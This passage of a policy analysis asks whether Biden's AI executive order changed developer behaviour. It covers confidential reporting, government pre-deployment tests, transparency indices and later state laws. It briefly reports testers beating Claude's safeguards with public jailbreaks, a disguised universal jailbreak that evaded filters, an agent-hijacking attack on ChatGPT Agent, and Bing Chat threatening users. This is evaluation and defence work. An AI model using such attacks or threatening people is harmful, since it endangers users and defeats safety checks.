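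| August 2024 | California's legislature passes a safety bill | Possible state duties, until the governor vetoed the bill in September |

The White House commitments make the order's effect hardest to isolate, because they covered nearly the same subjects as its reporting duty and came three months earlier. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had already promised to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and to protect unreleased weights. If one of them ran a biological test in March 2024, outsiders cannot tell whether it was keeping that promise, following its own policy or preparing an answer for BIS.

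### What companies told the government

The best direct evidence is a Commerce Department statement from October 2024, the order's first anniversary. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* reported that developers had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. These match the main subjects of section 4.2, so the reporting requirement did produce the kind of information that Biden had asked for.

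The statement doesn't name any company, give the number of reports, or mention any test, release or security measure that changed as a result. Officials were celebrating the order's achievements, so they had good reason to give such an example, even if only in general terms that identified no one. They may have had none, or their lawyers may have advised against giving one.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, came closest to claiming an effect. In a June interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he said the administration was using the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", but that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". The AI Safety Institute was going to publish guidance on testing by the end of July, and the government would base its questions to companies on it, so he expected companies to adjust their procedures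 in advance.

BIS's questions probably never influenced companies' testing in the way Buchanan forecast. His reasoning was sensible, since a company that expects BIS to ask whether it followed the guidance in testing for biological risks has a reason to follow it beforehand. But BIS sent its survey in January, six months before the institute published its first draft of the guidance, and there is no public sign of a second survey. The quarterly questions in BIS's draft rule could have given companies that reason, but the rule never took effect.

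He also acknowledged that the administration could not make companies publish information about their models and had no authority to require more secure AI systems.

Some people close to the companies saw little change. The Right to Warn statement, which complained about weak obligations, came out in June 2024, about four months after answers to the survey were due. A month later, Wasil and colleagues also saw "critical gaps in threat detection". None of these people could see what BIS had received, so they may have underestimated it.

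### The AI Safety Institute's agreements and tests

Government scientists got their first formal access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. NIST announced on 29 August 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that OpenAI and Anthropic would give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. NIST kept the texts of the agreements secret because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company could withhold a particular model or how much time the testers were supposed to get.

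Two published tests followed while the order was in force, both run jointly with the British institute. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each figure in brackets is the best comparison model's score in that test.

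| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving other AI models, with 100% as the best human result (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

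On these figures, neither model was a large step toward dangerous capabilities. In the American cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, so the institutes may have underestimated its abilities.

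The more worrying result was that the American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic learned of the findings before it released the model, but there is no public sign that it changed the model or its release date because of them.

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had criticized the order's lack of enforcement, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. But the release was easy to defend. Delaying this one model would have protected few people, because other companies' models had the same weakness and Claude scored well below human experts on most biology questions unless the testers gave it extra software.

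US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not set out to decide whether models should be released, and in their technical report they warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They had only brief access and expected users to find more ways around the safeguards. They published their findings on Claude 28 days after its release and those on o1 13 days after its release, too late to help customers decide whether to use the models on the first day.

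OpenAI had written its own rule about releases, and Section 4.2 of the order contained no similar rule. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI (2024) states that it may release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards is "medium" or lower on its own scale.

#### Did the order bring about the agreements?

The order probably helped. NIST said the tests would build on the order and the White House commitments, and the administration had announced the institute the week Biden signed it. Companies that had to answer the Commerce Department's questions also had a reason to stay on good terms with the department.

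But Britain's experience counts against giving the reporting duty much credit. Britain had no compulsory reporting scheme for large models. Even so, the news site MeriTalk reported that Anthropic gave the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute, UK AISI, for testing before its launch in June 2024, two months before the company signed the American agreement. UK AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies and linked it to the testing agreement at Bletchley. If Britain could get access to models without a reporting duty, the United States probably could have too.

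State law may also have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including the California bill. That bill was passing the legislature the same week. OpenAI had opposed it, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was important for testing to happen "at a national level". He may simply have liked the institute, but he also had a reason to show that California's rules were unnecessary.

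Anthropic's work on nuclear risks followed a similar course. In April 2024 it began testing its models with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration. Together they later built a program, called a classifier, to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in early tests, and Anthropic now uses it on real conversations, according to the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

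This was a real change in how a developer protects its model. The order had directed the Energy Department to develop tools for finding such hazards, so it may be partly responsible for the change. But the duty to report to BIS seems to have played no part.

### Safety frameworks and voluntary promises

Developers also wrote more rules for themselves. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These policies describe how a company will test and control its most capable models, and often what it will do if a test shows a dangerous ability.

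The order does not explain the timing of companies' safety frameworks very well. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before Biden signed the order, and companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, almost all of those after Trump revoked it. The promises companies made in Seoul are a better explanation, because those promises dealt directly with such frameworks, while the order's reporting duty did not require any company to have one.

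It is also unclear how much the frameworks constrain developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, partly drawn from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the paper found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word.

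The most useful source on what companies did is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by 31 December 2024, three weeks before the order was revoked. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

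The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it describes add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.)

These scores cannot show whether the order made a difference, because the researchers measured conduct only once and nobody knows what the companies would have scored in October 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so they are probably among the companies that BIS surveyed, which could explain the gap. But it could also be explained by their larger safety staffs, or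 by the fact that most of them had signed the commitments in the first round.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published about themselves, so confidential answers to BIS earned no points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it for their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Yet two months before the study's cutoff, the Commerce Department had said that developers were reporting test results, training plans and computing clusters under the order. A company could have tightened its security because of BIS's questions and still scored zero for security if it published nothing about the change.

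### Public transparency before, during and after

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a longer view. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score leading AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. They have published three editions, whose dates happen to fit the order's life quite well:

| Edition | Timing | Companies | Average score |
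|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The month Biden signed the order | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Seven months after the signing | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Almost 11 months after the revocation | 13 | 41 |

Transparency rose by 21 points after the signing, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports, and fell by 17 after the revocation. The details make it doubtful that the order caused these changes, although the timing suggests it did.

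Most of the rise probably came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, write that this produced new public information on 16.6 indicators per company, on average. Each indicator is worth one point, so without that information the 2024 average would have been roughly

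$$58 - 16.6 \approx 41,$$

only about four points above the first edition.

The fall is equally hard to interpret. For 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and set a higher bar for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine had an average of

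$$\frac{13 \times 40.69 - (32 + 26 + 14 + 14)}{9} \approx 49.$$

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the fall from 58. The harder indicators must account for some of the rest, though it is impossible to say how much.

Some companies probably became less open. Meta lost 29 points between the last two editions and OpenAI lost 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The new indicators alone would probably have caused more even losses. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

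But the Index measures what companies tell the public, while the order required them to report to the government in confidence. A developer could have answered every question from BIS and still scored zero on the Index. The order could have affected Index scores only indirectly, for example if staff who had already prepared test results for BIS found it easy to also publish them.

### What changed after the revocation

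If the order had influenced developers strongly, some of their practices should have lapsed when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The record is mixed:

| Practice | While the order was in force | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports to BIS | One survey | None publicly known |
| Companies with American testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
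| Government tests of models | Two published tests | More than 40 in total by May 2026 |
| Safety frameworks | Fewer than half of the 12 | More than half of the 12 |
| Public documents for new models | Long reports for major releases | Some late or missing |

Government testing grew. In May 2026 the renamed institute, CAISI, announced the three new agreements and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website (The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*), so there is again little public information about these arrangements.

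The clearest cases of government work changing a developer's conduct also date from after the revocation. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI. In about half of their attempts, they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

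The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing the product and others by retraining the programs that monitor conversations.

Anthropic described a bigger change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests, and disguised it so that Anthropic's filters missed it. Anthropic then redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method (Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)). In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI also credited its own research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

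Everyone involved wanted the partnership to look good, so some caution is reasonable. But a named flaw, a success rate and a repair time are much more specific than anything anyone has said about the reporting duty. These details also show that a company will sometimes describe such changes in public. None of the changes depended on a duty to report. The testers had deep access to the systems, sometimes including versions with the safeguards removed, and worked with the companies' engineers for months.

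The Trump administration also influenced a release without the order. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after negotiating with the government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

Publishing safety documents is the practice that seems to have weakened. Buchanan pointed out in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published lengthy reports on their testing with every major release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that in 2025 Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. (A model card describes how a model works, how the developer tested it and what its limits are.) Meta had been more open about Llama 3.1 405B the year before.

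Even here, the order is not an obvious explanation. It never required companies to publish documents, and British lawmakers who complained about Gemini 2.5 cited Google's own public commitments. The companies were also competing to release new models quickly, and the success of DeepSeek's R1 added to that pressure.

This comparison has other weaknesses. The revocation ended a reporting duty that had largely stopped working after BIS's one survey. Companies had also known since the November 2024 election that the order would probably be revoked, so any effect on their behavior could have faded well before January, and comparing the months on either side of the revocation would miss it. The new administration also changed the government's whole approach to AI at the same time, so even a sharp change in companies' behavior in January would not have shown that ending the reporting duty was the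 cause.

### How much the duty achieved

The government almost certainly learned more because of the reporting duty. Officials received test results, training plans and information about computing clusters from companies that had no other legal obligation to send them. It is less certain how much of this was new, since some developers published long safety reports anyway. But developers generally kept their training plans and security details to themselves, so officials probably learned the most about those from the survey.

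There is no comparable evidence that developers acted differently, though small effects are plausible. A company that has to certify its answers will probably have lawyers read them, and a lawyer who finds no biological test to report may well ask why, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

Large effects are less likely. If the duty had delayed a leading model by three months, many employees, customers and investors would have known, and news from these companies often leaks. No public account indicates that the tests of Claude and o1 delayed either model. The improvements that companies attributed to government work came from voluntary testing.

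Companies' answers to BIS's survey could partly settle whether developers behaved differently, especially if compared with the companies' internal records from early 2024. They would show whether a company ran a test or rewrote a security plan after receiving the questions. The answers remain confidential, and no company appears to have published its own.

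## The case for gathering information first

The order's defenders can argue that the reporting duty was meant to help the government learn enough to write good rules later, so they do not have to show that it changed what developers did. On this view, starting with a mild requirement is an advantage, because design mistakes do much less damage in a questionnaire than in a ban.

### Why officials might want to learn before they regulate

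The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the problem of controlling new technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A reporting duty is an attempt to learn sooner, while change is still easy. This fits Toner's explanation that the order required developers who did not understand their own systems to tell the government more. She also told TIME that the White House could do only a "tentative initial version" of some measures. On her account, the reports were the first part of a plan, and the second part was up to Congress.

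The fullest argument for reporting came out while the order was in force. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that policymakers who cannot see how a technology works and how people use it cannot decide what their rules should achieve. Their example is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not deal with foundation models at all. They also point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get an early look at new products. (Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so a company that would have to report had some part in the proposal.)

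The order's own threshold may be the best example in favor of gathering information first. If Congress had passed a licensing law in October 2023 for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, by 2026 it would have missed most of Anthropic's new Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Officials can revise a questionnaire far more easily than Congress can amend a law. Congress could have let an agency adjust the threshold, which weakens the argument a little, but the agency would still have needed information about the models to adjust it well.

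Licensing also requires a standard for approval. To approve or reject a chatbot, an official must know how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and how to measure it. In 2023 nobody had a settled answer. An official who only collects test results can develop a standard by comparing results from several companies.

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body needs good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond before it can use reports. They compare this combination to a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. Reading reports would have given officials practice, but Congress provided very little money for that work, and BIS had no clear authority to respond to a bad result.

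California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on the same problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's AI safety bill. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. The California report recommends "evidence-generating" policies, such as disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting incidents.

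Bommasani and colleagues also point out that information about companies' safety practices helps a government decide whether it needs further rules at all, a benefit that people who want strict rules tend to leave out. If the reports were reassuring, a first stage could succeed without leading to a second. An opinion piece in International Policy Digest defended the order against opponents of regulation with a similar argument, that better information and more expertise would lower the regulatory burden in the long run. That seems plausible, because if officials knew that only three of 15 companies had worrying models, they could leave the other 12 alone.

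### A worked example

A simple model shows when it pays to start with reports. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything:

- There is a 40% chance that frontier AI is dangerous. If it is, and nobody regulates it, the harm costs society 100.
- Licensing costs 30 in delays and lost benefits, and always prevents the harm.
- A reporting stage costs 1 and reveals whether the danger is real before any harm occurs.

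Doing nothing costs 40 on average, which is 40% of 100. Licensing immediately costs 30, whether or not the danger is real.

If the government starts with reports, it pays 1 and then needs licensing only if the danger turns out to be real. But it may fail to follow up. Let $q$ be the chance that the second stage never comes even though the reports show a danger. The average cost is then

$$1 + 0.4 \times [(1-q) \times 30 + q \times 100] = 13 + 28q.$$

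If the second stage is certain to come, reporting first costs 13, compared with 30 for licensing immediately. Reporting first still costs less as long as $13 + 28q < 30$, or $q$ is below about 0.61. A government could therefore fail to act on a real danger more than half the time and still do better, on average, by starting with reports. If it never acts, the cost is 41, which is the 40 from doing nothing plus 1 for the unused reports.

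That comparison is the right one for Congress, which could have created a licensing regime. Biden could not have done so alone. His realistic alternative to reporting was closer to doing nothing, and against that, reporting is better unless $q$ is above 0.96. (He had some options in between, such as contract terms, which the model leaves out.)

#### Harm during the delay

The model so far assumes that the harm waits until the government is ready. Now let $h$ be the chance that a real danger causes the full harm before the second stage would begin. The government avoids it only if it is willing to act and still has time, so the cost becomes

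$$13 + 28 \times [1 - (1-q)(1-h)].$$

| Chance of harm during the delay ($h$) | Cost of reporting first if $q$ = 25% | Reporting first beats licensing if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 61% |
| 20% | 24.2 | 51% |
| 40% | 28.4 | 35% |
| 60% | 32.6 | 2% |

Once $h$ is above about 61%, immediate licensing is better even if the second stage is certain. The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal. BIS had not finished its permanent reporting rule 448 days after Biden signed the order, and a licensing law would have had to come after that, so the delay would have lasted years.

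#### Other assumptions that matter

Reports also do not always reveal the truth. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They think such systems work best when the person reporting and the regulator both want the problem fixed. A developer that has just had an alarming test result may not want BIS to fix the problem. Suppose reports reveal a real danger only 70% of the time, with $q$ at 25% and $h$ at 20%. The expected loss from reporting first is then 29.2, barely less than from licensing.

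But the model also leaves out the defenders' main point, which is that ignorant regulators write bad rules. Suppose that a license designed in 2023 would have prevented only 80% of the harm, while one based on reports would prevent all of it. Immediate licensing would then cost

$$30 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 38,$$

and, if there is no harm during the delay, reporting first would be better for any $q$ below about 0.89.

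The size of the danger can reverse the result. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, still with a 40% chance, reporting first would make sense only if $q$ were below about 4%. If the chance of that larger harm were only 4%, the limit would rise to about 72%, because immediate licensing would probably be a waste. People who disagree about the order may therefore agree about how well governments follow up and differ only on how likely a catastrophe is.

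### When the second stage never comes

A government can always ask for more evidence before it acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a high standard of proof can delay action on AI until it is too late, and that the evidence officials are waiting for is biased.

Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so researchers study them less. And a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Finally, the companies that would have to obey new rules employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI.

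Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with tobacco and fossil fuel companies' earlier calls for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The history of tobacco regulation also suggests that a weak first stage can hinder a stronger second one. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers had good evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on packs. The weaker federal rules then overrode stricter efforts by the states.

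In the model, the first stage can itself raise $q$, because members of Congress who hear that the President has already dealt with frontier AI may feel less pressure to pass a law. The comparison with tobacco is only partial, though, because Biden's order did not stop states from writing their own rules, and there is no good evidence that it made Congress less likely to act.

#### What the defenders can answer

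Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it gives a government more reason to adopt process rules that make companies document and report what they are doing.

Several of the 15 measures they recommend resemble section 4.2, including registering large models, reporting internal risk assessments and describing security. They criticize the United States for having adopted too few of the 15. In a February 2025 comparison of six countries and the EU, they gave the United States full credit for its AI institute, partial credit for proposals on registering models and reporting computing power, and no credit for the other 12 measures.

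Biden also based the order's threshold on a prediction about the next generation of models, rather than waiting for proof of harm. If officials had accepted predictions as grounds for a second stage too, it could have come soon after. Bommasani and colleagues support this broader view of evidence, which includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They note that people can predict the terrible damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

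(The two groups are closer than they may seem. Casper and colleagues had called the proposals in an earlier article led by Bommasani "unworkably vague". Four months later, the California report recommended several measures from their list, including whistleblower protection, outside risk assessments and incident reporting.)

Developers may fear that reports will lead to ever stricter rules rather than delay them permanently. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. That is a good answer if policymakers interpret the evidence sensibly, but a company might reasonably worry about how they would react to one frightening test result.

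The best protection against permanent delay is probably to decide in advance how the government will respond to a bad report. Bommasani and colleagues discuss "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change, and recommend a concrete plan for using the disclosed information to make decisions. Section 4.2 had no such plan. For example, Biden could have told the Secretary of Commerce to send him and Congress a recommendation within 60 days of any report that a model substantially helped amateurs with biological weapons. That would have required no new power over companies, and it would have made the reports harder to ignore.

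The defense is therefore reasonable, but it supports the order as a first stage, so it depends partly on whether a second stage followed. A later section considers whether one did.

### What disclosure rules did in other industries

Some defenders hope that reporting will also make companies behave better while the government gathers information. Kolt and colleagues expect mandatory reports of test results to discourage developers from neglecting safety in order to move faster. Nobody has tested this properly for frontier AI, but economists have studied disclosure rules in several other industries.

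#### Drinking water

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to send their customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods.

In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead used this difference to study the rule's effect on 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail reports led suppliers to reduce their total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the rule, these larger suppliers had broken a standard about once every two years on average.

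The two economists later took part in a national study of 46,900 water systems, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). It matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar, smaller ones that only had to provide it on request, and compared how violations changed in each group after 1998. The duty to publish reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years studied. Mailing the reports or posting them online may have reduced violations further, but the evidence for that was weaker.

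These results are fairly strong. Their main weakness is the data, since federal auditors found that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. The national study also could not check whether suppliers timed their sampling to avoid finding violations.

#### Restaurant hygiene

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to post in their windows, two months after a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results.

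*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterward, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of the program to 83% by 2003.

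Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning and found that the cards reduced them by 20%. This became one of the best-known results in favor of disclosure.

The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more data and found that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterward with or without them. Using the same method, they also found an "effect" in other Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

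In a reply published with the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found a clear fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too, which is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation. Without the hospital data, it is also hard to rule out that scores rose because inspectors were generous.

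#### Toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires industrial plants to report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, but there is no comparison group, and other environmental rules became stricter during the same period.

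The inventory also has a threshold problem that resembles the order's. Lori Bennear, who worked on both water studies, used Massachusetts data in *What Do We Really Know* (2008) to examine how reporting thresholds affect what people can learn from such figures. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold no longer has to report. Its remaining pollution is then left out of the total, so pollution appears to fall by more than it did. Similarly, a government that counted only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations could have underestimated in 2026 how many powerful models there were.

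#### Hospital report cards

Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. The study found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients, who were less likely to raise a surgeon's death rate, and that sicker patients did worse. Jin and Leslie cite an earlier version of this work as an example of information that may leave people worse off.

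A developer can avoid bad results more easily than a surgeon can because it designs its own tests. The order did not protect companies from legal liability for what they reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest such protection, so that a reporting duty doesn't discourage testing, along with penalties for misreporting.

### Why these results say little about the order

All four of these rules gave information to the public. The order gave it only to the government, in confidence.

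| Rule | Who produced the information | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water reports | Water suppliers | Customers |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Anyone at the door |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Industrial plants | The public, including investors |
| Hospital report cards | Hospitals and state agencies | Patients and doctors |
| Section 4.2 of the order | AI developers | Federal officials |

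A diner who sees a C in a restaurant's window can eat somewhere else, and an investor can sell shares in a polluting company. Customers of the company in the earlier example could not have responded to a report they never saw by switching to a safer chatbot. Bennear and Olmstead originally thought water suppliers had feared public complaints. BIS's confidential files could not have produced that kind of pressure either.

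In two of the cases, the government had the information before the public did. Massachusetts water suppliers already reported their violations to the state before 1998, and Los Angeles inspectors already had the hygiene scores. Any improvement came after the public saw the information too. The order similarly required developers to report to the government, not the public, which is a reason to doubt that the reports alone would have improved their conduct.

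Even some supporters of reporting wanted more people to see the information. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing findings about risks with independent experts and other developers that also report, but sharing commercially sensitive details only with the government. Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. They accept that some details should stay confidential, presumably including instructions for making a pathogen.

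One explanation for the water results might also apply to the order. Baker and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on customers' income, education or politics, which makes public pressure a less likely cause. They now think suppliers probably learned from preparing the reports and improved their procedures, though they could not test this directly. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier considered that unlikely, because the suppliers already had the data. If the newer view is right, a confidential report could also help. For example, a developer answering BIS's questions might notice that nobody had tested its model for biological risks.

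The other differences mostly make the order look weaker. Water suppliers had to meet legal limits for about 90 contaminants, so a report could show that a supplier had broken the law. A developer's report could not show that a model had failed, because the order set no standard for models to meet.

None of these studies tested the main argument for gathering information first, which is that officials who receive reports will later write better rules. The national water study could not have tested this, because Baker and colleagues ended their study period in 2001 so that later changes in the water standards would not confuse their results.

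## What later US rules show about disclosure and stronger duties

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI since Trump revoked the order, and each requires more of developers than section 4.2 did. This gives some support to the order's defenders, who expected reporting to lead to stronger rules. But none of the laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. Critics of the order also wanted larger penalties. California's law has them, but the state did not apply them in the law's first serious test, in July 2026, because officials decided the law did not cover the incident.

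### What California added to the order

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and, like the order, relies on developers to describe their own safety work. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

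These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, whereas Biden's order did not require companies to publish anything. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

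Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The order had no such requirement.

SB 53 might also help the employee in the earlier example, who thought her company's release of a dangerous chatbot was reckless but lawful. If her job includes assessing such risks, the law bars the company from punishing her for warning the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. A late amendment removed contractors from this protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

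SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It does not set a level of safety that models must meet. But it does make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, or failing to report an incident (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

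Suppose the chatbot company has promised in its framework never to release a model that gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. Releasing the chatbot would then break the law. If the company has promised only that senior managers will weigh the risks against the benefits, the same release would probably be legal. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments, though there is no evidence that SB 53 caused this.

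### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a much-changed version on 27 March 2026. The new version closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Another is that large developers will pay fees to fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The order had no such funding. But the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts contained.

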